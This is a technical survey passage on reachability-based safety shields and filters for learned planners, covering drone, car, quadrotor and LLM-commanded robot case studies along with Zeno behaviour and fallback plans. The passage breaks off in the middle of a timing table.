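The last step of the proof has a gap. The planner transition changes the agent and the environment through the joint update, and no check covers the result if the shield rejects the next goal. Suppose the drone must never have a full tank in the top right corner, where the water is. The shield approves a flight there with an empty tank, but the tank fills on arrival and the system becomes unsafe. The shield then rejects every goal because every tube starts in the unsafe set, but only after the violation has occurred. An environment transition that occurs while no goal is set can cause the same problem.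 The shield can close the gap by applying these updates to the arrival states and checking the results before it approves the flight.

The proof uses no property of the planner, so with the repair, the theorem holds even if the network has random weights, changes after every flight, or has been altered by an attacker. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability analysis to robots controlled by large language models, a field in which developers have mostly relied on testing.

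The theorem does not guarantee progress. A drone that shuttles between two safe cells without ever fighting the fire satisfies it, and so does a shield that rejects every goal. The theorem also does not cover anything outside the model, such as an obstacle missing from the map. The drone's equations assume a constant mass, but a real drone is heavier when its tank is full, so its path may differ from the modeled one.

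### When the tubes come from simulations

The theorem assumes that the tool's sets contain every reachable state. Potok's implementation uses DryVR, whose sets do so only if the bound it learns from simulations is correct. If each of the 256 stored tubes independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a dangerous run, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 per cent. A faulty stored tube would also lead to the same wrong result every time the planner proposed that flight.

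When the equations are known, a bound can be computed without learning. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* describes one based on the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the rate of change can differ between two states relative to the distance between them. Over time t, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt). This bound is always correct but often too loose to be useful. For the point in the plane, L is 1, so a starting box that extends 0.2 metres to each side grows to 16.8 metres under the bound by the time of arrival, while the true set shrinks by the same factor of 84.

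Since the drone's equations are known, a tool such as Flow* or CORA could compute the tubes from them, and the theorem would apply without change. This may take some work because the drone's controller uses the two-argument arctangent. Sibai and colleagues could not use Flow* for their aircraft because their interface to it did not support that function.

### Making sure the agent arrives

Potok assumes goal-tracking in his model, but Alice's failure at a sharp corner shows that a real controller may not have this property. His drone follows a smooth reference trajectory to the goal. One part of the controller computes the thrust and rotation that the trajectory requires, and another corrects deviations from it. He does not prove that this controller brings the drone into the guard from every state. If the drone has not reached the guard by time T, the check does not cover the rest of its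 flight.

The shield could test for arrival using the tube it has already computed. If the last set in the tube lies inside the guard, every run has arrived, so the shield would only need to reject goals that fail this test. The test would also make the compactness argument unnecessary, because passing it confirms that the chosen T is long enough.

In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) check planned paths before a robot follows them. Their planners are generative models with millions of parameters, but tools that compute reachable sets through a neural network can handle only a few hundred neurons. They therefore train a separate network of at most 100 neurons that steers the robot along whatever path it receives. To check a path, they keep it fixed and analyse only this small network and the robot's equations of motion. The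 path passes if all the reachable sets are safe and the last one lies inside the goal region. Paths that pass go into a library, and the robot later picks the ones closest to what the original planner would do.

Nath and colleagues assume nothing about the planner, but they need a known limit on disturbances. Their model advances in discrete time steps, so the reachable sets cover the robot's state at each step but not its motion in between, and the analysis could miss a thin obstacle that lies between two steps.

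### Bounding the tracking error

Another approach is to accept that the machine will stray from its planned path and compute how far. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model for the planner, such as a point that can move in any direction at a limited speed, and a realistic model of the machine, with inertia and bounded wind. It treats tracking as a game in which the machine moves to reduce its distance from the point, while the point and the wind act to increase it. Solving the game gives the largest distance that can arise if the machine plays optimally, and a controller that keeps the machine within that distance.

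A one-dimensional example shows where this distance comes from. Suppose the point moves at speeds of up to s and can reverse instantly, while the machine accelerates at no more than a. If both are moving together at speed s and the point reverses, the machine needs 2s/a seconds to match its new velocity, and their relative position changes by 2s²/a in that time. The machine does best to trail the point by s²/a and end up the same distance away on the other side, so no controller can guarantee a smaller error. With a = 2 metres per second squared, the bound is 0.5 metres when s is 1 metre per second and 0.125 metres when s is half that.

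The planner then enlarges each obstacle by this bound. If its path avoids the enlarged obstacles, the machine avoids the real ones. This holds for any planning algorithm whose plans obey the simple model, because the game already covers the worst such plan. The guarantee would not cover a neural network whose plan made the point jump 3 metres sideways.

Chen and colleagues computed a tracking error bound of about 0.9 metres for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The planning point moves at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the wind adds at most 0.1. In a simulation with the worst possible wind, the error stayed below the bound. With a bound of this size, a guard for the drone's goals would have to extend at least 0.9 metres from its centre in each direction, so that the quadrotor is certain to be inside when the planning point reaches the centre.

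The bound does not depend on the map, so it only has to be computed once, but the computation is slow. It took about 12 hours for the quadrotor, and was that fast only because the quadrotor's equations split into parts with at most four variables. A five-variable car model whose equations did not split took 23 hours. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) handles more variables by using DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the solution of the game. However, a learned solution may be wrong, so the resulting bound may be unsound, as with DryVR's learned bounds.

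Assuming the worst possible plan also rules out safe flights. This is a particular problem when the goal is close to an obstacle, as in parallel parking. In *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation*, Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024) allow only a fixed family of trajectories and estimate the tracking error for those. They report reaching goals near obstacles where FaSTrack failed, and in simulation their method parks a drifting car between two others. However, the planner can choose only from that family, and the obstacles have to stand still.

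### Starting states with any speed

A flight has to start from a compact set of states, but the drone's observation leaves out its height, speed and orientation. The first step of Algorithm 1 therefore collects states with arbitrarily high speeds, and no finite tube contains all the flights that start from them.

The version with stored tubes may avoid this problem, because its flights start from guards instead of whole cells. Potok defines each guard as a box in all nine continuous variables, but he specifies only its two horizontal sides. If the other seven variables have limits too, the starting set is compact, but the drone counts as having arrived only once it is slow and nearly level, which is harder for the controller to achieve. If the guard limits only the horizontal position, a drone that crosses the box at full speed counts as having arrived, and the next flight starts at that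 speed.

*A Modular Framework for Motion Planning using Safe-by-Design Motion Primitives* (Vukosavljev, Kroeze and colleagues, 2019) builds the limits into the controllers. The paper divides space into equal boxes and designs a few motion primitives, each a feedback controller for crossing a box or staying inside it. In one dimension these are Hold, Forward and Backward. Each primitive has a set of positions and speeds from which it works. One primitive may follow another only if every state in which the earlier one can leave its box lies in the set from which the later one works. For example, Forward or Hold may follow Forward, but Backward may not.

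These conditions make every permitted sequence safe, as long as the robot stays in boxes without obstacles. Because the robot's equations do not depend on its position, the designer has to check the conditions for only one box. The planner may use any method to choose among the permitted primitives, and a shield for the planner would need only a table. Vukosavljev and colleagues flew a group of small quadrocopters this way.

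The tradeoff is less freedom of movement. A drone that uses Forward in two directions at once may leave its box through either side or through the corner, so all three neighbouring boxes must be free. The main theorem also guarantees that the drone reaches the goal, but only from starting states from which the chosen policy always leads there. A policy that circles forever has no such states.

### A wind that the shield does not know

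The check has to allow for everything that can happen in the environment during a flight. Potok's shield is supposed to predict how the fire spreads, but it has no information about the wind.

His experiments avoid this problem because the only danger is a collision with an obstacle, and the obstacles stand still, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the fire spreads. If flying over a burning cell were also unsafe, the shield would have to consider every possible wind. If a fire can spread to any of the eight cells around it, a fire in one corner of a four-by-four map could reach the opposite corner in three updates, and the shield would have to reject nearly every long flight. Measuring the wind, even roughly, would rule out many of these cases.

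The same wind pushes the drone, but the drone's equations have no term for it. Chen and colleagues include one, and their guarantee holds only while gusts stay within the limit they set. Borquez and colleagues state a similar condition for their walking robot, which they tested with two low-level controllers, one model-based and one learned. The robot's safety depends on a single allowance for disturbances, which must cover errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, unmodelled contact with its surroundings, and any difference between the planned motion and what the controller does. A larger allowance covers more of these errors but leaves fewer goals that the planner can prove safe.

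### The first goal

Theorem 1 also requires the shield to approve the goal in every initial state. An engineer can meet this requirement by running Algorithm 1 before take-off. Potok's initial states include many maps, so the check has to cover each map on which the drone may start. Alternatively, the drone can start with no goal and get one through re-plan transitions. The induction still works as long as the initial state is not unsafe, but the drone can take off only if the shield approves a goal.

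## Experiments in which reachable sets filter a learned planner

Potok tested his shield in 2018 by training planners on a laptop for the fire-fighting drone. He used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two neural networks together. The actor picks the drone's next cell, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. When a choice turns out better than the estimate, the algorithm makes that choice more likely.

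In all five scenarios the drone starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four map, the water is in the top right corner, and a single fire starts at intensity 4:

| Scenario | Fire | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottom left, does not spread | one, on the straight line from water to fire |
| 2 | bottom left, spreads right | as in scenario 1 |
| 3 | bottom row, third column, does not spread | several around the fire |
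| 4 | bottom row, third column, spreads left | some on the way from water to fire |
| 5 | second row, third column, spreads down and left | three, in the column below the water |

### Three filters for one drone

The first filter uses the stored reach tubes, one for each of the 256 pairs of cells. The second filter picks one drone state that matches the observation, simulates one flight from it, and approves the goal if that flight is safe. The third draws a straight line from the drone to a point in the goal's guard. The second and third filters need less computation, but neither is sound, because the drone may start elsewhere in its cell and does not fly in a straight line.

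| Scenario | Line: checks | Line: unsafe trajectories | Simulation: checks | Simulation: unsafe trajectories | Reach sets: checks | Reach sets: unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,431 | 34 | 18,809 | 20 | 256 | 0 |
| 2 | 575,934 | 3,560 | 487,482 | 361 | 256 | 0 |
| 3 | 68,929 | 2,792 | 56,071 | 1,136 | 256 | 0 |
| 4 | 244,611 | 4 | 136,335 | 397 | 256 | 0 |

In scenario 3, the line filter approved about 54,600 proposals, and about 5 per cent of them led to unsafe trajectories. The simulation filter did better than the line filter in three scenarios and much worse in the fourth. Each planner was trained with a different filter, so the counts also depend on which flights each planner tended to propose.

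The reach sets rejected 132 of the 256 pairs in scenario 1, which is a lot for one obstacle. If the obstacle fills its cell, the straight line between the two cell centres crosses it for 81 pairs, including the 31 that start or end there, and touches one of its corners for another 26. At least 25 of the rejected flights therefore follow lines that miss the obstacle. Some of these may still be dangerous, since the drone can start anywhere in a box, but others are probably false alarms. Even with all three filters, the learner had enough routes left to find optimal or near-optimal planners for the first four scenarios.

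The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The tubes come from simulations of Potok's drone model, and the drone flew only in that model, so the experiment could not reveal an error in the model's equations. He describes no independent test of the approved flights, such as one with wind or with the added weight of the drone's water. All the obstacles were stationary.

### Checking and training times

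| Scenario | Checking, line | Checking, simulation | Checking, reach sets | Training, line | Training, simulation | Training, reach sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:08 | 0:06 | 0:22 | 1:16 | 0:55 | 2:10 |
| 2 | 2:37 | 9:57 | 0:22 | 15:43 | 15:30 | 5:05 |
| 3 | 1:46 | 1:43 | 0:21 | 2:14 | 2:03 | 8:54 |
| 4 | 3:41 | 3:02 | 0:07 | 7:32 | 4:13 | 4:42 |
| 5 | – | – | 0:13 | – | – | 187:03 |

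In scenario 1, computing a reach tube took about 5 seconds and a line check about 18 milliseconds. At that speed, the line filter takes 22 minutes to make about 72,000 checks. It made eight times as many in scenario 2.

This advantage comes mostly from storing the verdicts rather than from using reach sets. The obstacles stand still, so the line filter could have stored its verdicts too, and 256 line checks would have taken less than five seconds. Scenario 3 had the most rejections (195) but took three times as long as scenario 4, which had 156. This doesn't fit Potok's further suggestion that checking takes less time when more cells are unsafe.

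The training times are a poor basis for comparing the filters. Training with reach sets was fastest in scenario 2 and slowest in scenarios 1 and 3. Potok attributes such differences to the networks' random initial weights and concedes that a fair comparison would need several runs of each combination.

In scenario 5, the fire spreads in two directions, so the planner may face as many as 62.5 million states, compared with 160 in scenario 1. The number of checks is still 256. After 187 hours of training, the learner had no viable plan for putting out the fire. Potok blames a preset limit on training time and writes that more training would "definitely" have led to an optimal policy, because the rewards were still rising. Rising rewards don't establish that, since learning can level off at a poor plan. The run with the line filter got stuck in one episode for a day, and Potok did not try the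 simulation filter.

### When to check and when to filter

Potok describes three points at which the checking can happen:

| Checking | Procedure | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The computer checks all flights once, and the filter looks up each proposal. | A rejected proposal brings a penalty instead of a crash, and the lookup takes almost no time. |
| During training | The computer checks each proposal when the planner makes it. | The learner gets the same feedback, but every check slows it down. |
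| After training | The computer checks the finished planner and records its unsafe choices, and training starts again from scratch. | The learner may crash while it explores, and each failed check costs a whole training run. |

He used the first procedure for reach sets and the second for the other filters, and did not test the third. Checking in advance requires predictable surroundings and a finite list of flights. Checking during training can account for a new obstacle or a fresh wind measurement if the computer is fast enough.

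Designers can also restrict the learner to safe options. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the learner flies a simulated quadrotor by switching between controller settings that were all proved safe beforehand. Switching between two safe controllers can be dangerous, so the proof uses a single function, similar to an energy, that works for every setting.

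*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a cost model to score each goal between 0 and 1 instead of using reachable sets. According to the paper, the planner may then choose a goal that is in a safe region but that the low-level controller cannot reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. A reach tube would reveal this problem because it covers the whole flight.

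### A shield built from samples

Potok needs only 256 checks because every flight starts in one of sixteen boxes. Other machines need a new decision many times a second, whatever state they are in. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) constructs shields for such machines. In its main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit only works when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. A state is unsafe when the ball is almost at rest on the floor.

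The method has five steps:

1. Divide the state space, here height and velocity, into a grid of equal cells.
2. For each cell and action, simulate one period of 0.1 seconds from several evenly spaced points, and record the cells where the simulations end.
3. Mark every cell that contains no unsafe state.
4. Unmark each cell in which every action has a recorded outcome outside the marked cells. Repeat until nothing changes.
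5. In each cell that is still marked, allow the actions whose recorded outcomes are all marked.

The last three steps solve a safety game, in which the player picks an action and an opponent picks the worst recorded outcome of that action. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many cells.

In the second step, a reachability tool could compute a set that contains every possible outcome. Brorholt and colleagues tried this with JuliaReach on a grid of 3.6 million cells. The computation took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for simulations from 16 points per cell. Larger time steps cut JuliaReach's time to 24.5 hours, but made its sets so loose that it classified the ball's starting state as unsafe.

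These are the sizes and computing times for four of the case studies, with four sample points along each dimension of a cell:

| Case study | Task | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | keep the ball in play | 3.6 million | 19 min |
| Cruise control | follow a car closely without hitting it | 1.5 million | 36 min |
| Voltage converter | keep the output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts | 7.0 million | 1 h 19 min |
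| Oil pump | keep the stored volume between two limits | 1.1 million | 5 h 23 min |

Brorholt and colleagues tested four shields by letting an agent choose at random among the actions each shield allowed. None of the runs was unsafe.

### Why the guarantee is statistical

A set of samples can miss possible outcomes that an over-approximation would include, so the shield may allow a dangerous action. With 900,000 cells and two sample points per dimension, the shield for the ball let the agent reach an unsafe state. With four points per dimension, all one million runs were safe.

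The voltage converter shows that passing such a test can reveal little about the underlying game. On a coarse grid, using two points per dimension produced a shield that passed every test run. Using three points revealed outcomes that the first computation had missed, and with these included, the game had no safe strategy from the starting state.

A million runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 5 runs in a million fail. (For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues give a limit of 1 in a million, which would take about five million runs to show.) If a cruise-control run lasts two minutes, a thousand cars complete 30,000 runs an hour, and the test results would be compatible with a crash about every six hours. A trained planner may also make the shield fail more often than a random one would. If it is rewarded for following closely, it will spend much of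 its time at the edge of what the shield allows, where missing a possible outcome is most dangerous.

The method has since become part of Uppaal, a widely used verification tool. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this implementation computed a shield with 1.43 million cells for the ball in 218 seconds. A second program merged the cells into 2,972 rectangular regions, which makes the shield easier to fit on a small embedded chip. Under this shield, a trained player kept the ball in play in all 10,000 runs, hitting it about 35 times per run.

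A change of variables reduces the computation even further. A falling ball gains speed as it loses height, but its mechanical energy stays the same. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy, they needed 1,300 cells and 5 seconds of computation. Grids are still impractical for Potok's drone, which has nine continuous variables.

### Learning under the shield

Brorholt and colleagues also compared shields that are active during training with shields that designers add afterwards. For cruise control, the cost is the distance to the car ahead, added up over the run:

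| Shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added after training, replacement with the fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added after training, replacement with the lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | – |

The planner trained under the shield kept a distance 39 per cent smaller than the first planner in the table, and even the best choice of replacement actions recovered only a little of the difference. A planner trained without a shield can learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. When the shield later blocks one of them, the car ends up in situations that the rest of the strategy handles poorly. Penalising unsafe behaviour during training reduced the number of violations but did not rule them out.

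*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run, even though it takes options away. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Such a filter never alters a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. The filtered actions always form a safe policy, whatever the learner proposes, so the learner cannot do better than the best safe policy.

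The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with false alarms. If the best plan needs a flight that Potok's shield wrongly rejects, training cannot recover that plan. In simulations of a small car, Oh and colleagues used a filter that approves an action only if the car can still stop safely afterwards. The filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final rewards were at least as high as without a filter. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations.

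Filters can still slow learning. Many replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the safe speed limit is 2 metres per second, commands of 3, 5 and 9 all become 2 and earn the same reward, so a learner that proposes 9 gets no signal to go lower. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They find that it does more harm when the filter is part of the policy network than when the learner treats it as part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With suitable remedies, either arrangement can work well.

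### A quadrotor under a ceiling

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for a machine about as complex as Potok's drone. Its simulated quadrotor has ten state variables and must follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling of 3 metres.

Their filter ensures that the quadrotor can always fly safely to a small region of states, where they prove that a simple controller keeps it inside. They train a backup policy to fly there quickly and safely. At each decision, the filter simulates the backup flight from the current state and calculates how different commands would affect it. It then picks the command closest to the learner's that keeps a safe backup flight available. The backup policy needs no proof, because if it is bad at reaching the region, the filter just allows fewer commands.

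Yun and colleagues assume that the filter has the quadrotor's exact state and equations, so only one backup flight is possible and a single simulation is enough, unlike in Potok's experiment. With wind or sensor errors, many backup flights would be possible, and the filter would have to compute a reachable set instead.

Yun and colleagues trained ten planners and tested each on 1,000 flights. All 10,000 flights stayed below the ceiling, with a typical position error of 0.59 metres. A hand-designed backup policy was equally safe, but the error rose to 1.34 metres because it needed a stricter filter. Heavy penalties without a filter kept 99.9 per cent of flights safe, with an error of 1.14 metres. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds.

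Adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe but made the tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse, which agrees with the cruise-control result. When Yun and colleagues instead removed the filter from a planner trained with it, none of the flights were safe, because the planner had learned to rely on the filter to stay below the ceiling.

### Learning the wind on a real drone

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) used reachable sets to filter a learner's commands to a real Crazyflie, a small drone, as it flew through a narrowing artificial canyon. Air pushed back by the walls disturbs the drone more as the canyon narrows. A filter that always assumed the worst disturbance would reject many harmless commands, so their filter predicts limits on the disturbance from recent flight data and uses them to compute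 reachable sets as zonotopes. It allows a command if the reachable set avoids the walls and the drone could still return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over and the learner skips that training step.

They report that this made training less restrictive without compromising safety. However, the disturbance limits are three standard deviations either side of the predicted mean. Even if the prediction is right and the disturbances are normally distributed, about one in 370 falls outside these limits, so the sets are not sound. The learner also had a modest training goal, which was to match the conventional controller's commands.

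### Repairing a planner after training

Checking after training wastes less work if the next round of training builds on the planner that failed. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision-tree planners, which assign one action to each box of states and are therefore easier to analyse than neural networks. The program computes the reachable sets and finds the first one that contains an unsafe state. By then it is usually too late to avoid the failure, so the program traces the set back several steps. Half of the new training episodes start from the states it finds there, and the rest start normally so that the planner does not lose what it has already learned.

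The experiments tested the method on two standard control problems. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a planner counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned a planner that had failed this check into one that passed. A planner that passes needs no filter afterwards, as long as the model is accurate.

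The other problem is to balance a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps. Retraining raised the average number of steps with a safety proof from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds of retraining with the traced states achieved as much as ten rounds without them. König and colleagues found that high rewards were a poor guide to safety here. None of the planners with nearly the maximum reward passed the check for all 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps.

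## What happens when no safe goal is found

A shield can reject the planner's bad goals but cannot propose a replacement. In his proof of Theorem 1, Potok assumes that the planner eventually proposes a cell the shield approves, but his definitions do not guarantee that such a cell exists. If none exists, the automaton re-plans forever without time advancing in the model. A real drone would keep moving while its computer searches, at 10 metres per second if that was its speed on arrival.

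Potok's training program differs from the automaton in how it handles a rejection. It takes no action and goes on to the next step, so the simulated drone can wait in mid-air for as long as the planner keeps making bad proposals.

### Zeno behaviour, deadlock and livelock

A run shows Zeno behaviour if it makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time, as the bouncing ball's does. It is named after Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must first run half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on.

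In *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, Johansson gives an example in which this hides a failure. Two leaking tanks share one hose. The hose adds 4 units of water per unit of time to whichever tank it points at, while the tanks lose 2 and 3 units. A controller must keep at least 1 unit in each tank, so it moves the hose to a tank as soon as that tank drops to 1. Both tanks start with 2 units, and the hose starts at the first. The controller moves the hose after 0.33 units of time and again after 1.17. From then on, each round of two moves takes a third as long as the one before, and the controller makes infinitely many moves by time 2. Real tanks would drop below 1 unit soon afterwards, because together they lose more than the hose supplies. The model has no states after time 2, so a reachability analysis would find the controller safe.

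The switching speeds up because the hose cannot keep the levels in both tanks from falling. The first tank needs it for half the time and the second for three quarters, which adds up to more than the time available. In *Analysis of Zeno Behaviors in Hybrid Systems*, Heymann, Lin and colleagues study systems like this one, in which every variable changes at a constant rate in each mode. They prove that, under some further conditions, every run is Zeno exactly when no division of time between the modes keeps all the variables from falling. Forcing a delay between moves would let time advance in the model, but, as Heymann and colleagues point out, it would not show whether the original system has a safe controller.

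In the tanks, water flows between one jump and the next. *Certifying the LTL Formula p Until q in Hybrid Systems* (2021) calls such runs "genuinely Zeno" and separates them from runs that end in jumps alone, as the re-plan loop does. Deadlock and livelock are different again:

| Condition | Jumps | Time in the model | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | none possible | may pass or stand still | the planner has crossed every cell off its list and proposes nothing |
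| Livelock | continue without progress | passes | the drone shuttles between two safe cells while the fire burns |
| Zeno behaviour | infinitely many | never gets past some limit | the automaton re-plans forever at one instant |

The same fault can belong to different categories in the model and in the physical system. On a real drone, each proposal takes some milliseconds, so endless re-planning is a livelock in the software, and the drone keeps flying while the software re-plans.

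Bowman and Gomez (2006), in *How to stop time stopping*, call a state a timelock if no run from it lets time continue without limit. They warn that an error that a timelock hides from the analysis can still appear in the finished system. A single Zeno run does less harm. Gómez and Bowman (2006), in *Compositional Detection of Zeno Behaviour in Timed Automata*, note that Zeno runs do not compromise the verification of safety. If the shield would approve one cell that the network never proposes, an analysis that follows every approved goal still includes the flight to that cell and everything after it. If the shield rejects all the cells, the analysis has no later state to examine.

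One way to rule out Zeno timelocks is to check that every loop of transitions resets a clock that must reach some positive value before the loop can close. Each round then takes at least a minimum time. A designer could add such a clock to Potok's re-plan loop, for example to allow one proposal every 0.05 seconds. The model would then also need an equation for the drone's motion while it has no goal, and the shield would have to check that motion too. This supports the argument by Zheng, Lee and Ames in *Beyond Zeno* (2006) that Zeno behaviour is a sign of an incomplete model. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) likewise describes it as a by-product of abstraction that does not occur in real physical systems.

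### A safe state with no safe continuation

Even an instant search cannot help if no safe goal exists. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 65 metres ahead, on a road too narrow to steer round it. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A filter checks plans that last one second and approves any plan without a collision in that second:

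| Time | Distance to obstacle | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Plan that the filter approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | keep the speed |
| 1 s | 45 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | keep the speed |
| 2 s | 25 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | brake fully |
| 3 s | 7.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | none |

After three seconds the car is about to crash, although it has not touched anything and every plan it followed was collision-free. Its last chance to brake in time was at 40 metres, after 1.25 seconds. The filter detects no fault until almost two seconds later.

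Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. This is the same idea as the backward set with a free choice of control, which takes a lot of computation for machines with many variables. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) applies the idea to a robot with limited sensors, and counts a state as an inevitable collision state if the robot cannot avoid leaving the region it knows to be free. By this stricter definition, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can see only 30 metres of road is in such a state, even if the road beyond is empty.

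### Accepting only plans with a safe ending

The usual remedy is for the filter to accept a plan only if it ends in a manoeuvre that the machine can safely continue forever. The machine keeps the last accepted plan as a fallback. This avoids computing the set of lost states. A car can brake and stay stopped, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, may be able to circle.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, give a general version. It requires a backup set, which is a set of safe states together with a controller that keeps the machine inside it. The filter, called gatekeeper, works as follows at each decision:

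1. Take the planner's proposed trajectory and choose a time at which to leave it.
2. From that point, add a backup trajectory that reaches the backup set within a fixed time.
3. Check the combined trajectory for safety until it reaches the backup set.
4. Repeat this for other departure times, and commit to the safe trajectory that deviates least from the proposal.
5. If none is safe, continue with the trajectory committed earlier.

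The check covers a limited time, but the conclusion holds for all time, because the backup controller keeps the machine safe once it has arrived. The argument that the machine is never without a safe plan is an induction:

- At the start, the machine has a committed trajectory that is safe forever.
- At each later decision, it either commits to a new trajectory with this property or keeps the old one. Whatever remains of a trajectory that is safe forever is also safe forever.

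With this rule, the car's first plan is to drive on for one second and then brake. This plan needs 60 metres and 65 are available, so the filter accepts it. A second later, the same proposal would need 60 metres, but only 45 are left. The filter can let the car drive on for just under a quarter of a second, or the car can brake at once, as the accepted plan provides, and stop 5 metres short of the obstacle.

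In control engineering, recursive feasibility means that having one acceptable plan guarantees that the next one exists. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) achieves this by dropping the first input of the previous plan, keeping the rest, and using a known safe controller to add a final input.

The filter does not reduce performance before the departure time, because the committed trajectory follows the proposal until then. Agrawal and Panagou use the total of the cost function after the departure time as an upper limit on how much worse the trajectory is than the best safe one. In a simulated formation flight around obstacles and the ranges of hostile weapons, they found nearly optimal trajectories in 1 per cent of the time a standard optimisation program took.

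The rule also prevents endless re-planning at one instant, because it gives the machine something to do while the planner searches. Potok's drone could hover as its fallback, provided the guard of its current cell is clear of obstacles and the controller holds the drone there. The model would also need a pause between proposals, during which the drone hovers and time passes, because keeping the old goal would immediately trigger another planner transition.

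A fallback does not produce progress. If the planner keeps generating plans that drive the stopped car forward, the filter keeps rejecting them, and this livelock leaves the car in front of the obstacle.

### What the induction takes for granted

The argument is only as good as the claim that the fallback is safe, which depends on several things:

| Assumption | What the car needs at 20 m/s | What can go wrong |
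|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second | on a wet road with half the grip, it needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40 |
| Static obstacles | a clear space ahead that stays clear | somebody steps into the last 5 metres |
| Sensing range | a view of at least 60 metres for one second of driving and then braking | with a view of 30 metres, its speed must not exceed 13 m/s |
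| Computing time | a verdict on the next plan before the current one starts to brake | the car brakes although the road is clear |

A late check result makes the car slow down but does not endanger it, as long as the new plan and its check start from where the car will be when the result arrives. If a check takes 0.2 seconds, the car moves 4 metres in the meantime.

Moving obstacles are harder to handle. Agrawal and Panagou let the safe region change over time, but the backup set must then stay inside that region at all future times. A stopped car meets this condition only if nobody drives into it, and no choice of braking point can guarantee that.

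### A language model as the planner

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, by Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, applies this kind of fallback to a robot that takes its commands from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The prompt describes the robot's position and heading, the distances measured by its laser scanner and the distance to the target. GPT-4o replies with a speed and a turning rate for each of the next three steps, or five for the second robot.

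Instead of using equations of motion, the safety layer computes reachable sets from 600 steps that the robot recorded beforehand in an empty space. For each step of a plan, it proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a linear model to the recorded steps and apply it to the current set.
2. Compare the model's predictions with the recordings, and add a box that covers the largest errors.
3. Add a margin for combinations of state and command that lie between the recorded ones.
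4. Add a set that covers the random disturbances.

The margin in the third step depends on a Lipschitz constant L and the covering radius δ. Here L is for the next state instead of the rate of change, and δ is the largest distance from any combination to the nearest recorded one.

If one of the sets overlaps an obstacle, the layer tries to repair the plan. A linear program computes a number v, which is at most 1 exactly when the set and the obstacle overlap. The layer computes the gradient of v with respect to the commands, changes the commands in small steps to raise v above 1, and then checks the sets again. The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient, which would lower v, but the text makes clear that the aim is to raise it. If the repair does not succeed within one time step, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan. Every accepted plan has to end with the robot at rest.

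The safety theorem follows by the same induction as before. The robot can brake at the start, and from then on it always has a new safe plan or an old one. Hafez and colleagues assume that the obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can stop within a known number of steps.

They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, among blocks and in a furnished house. These are the times for the reachability check on an ordinary computer:

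| Obstacles | 3-step plan | 5-step plan | 10-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
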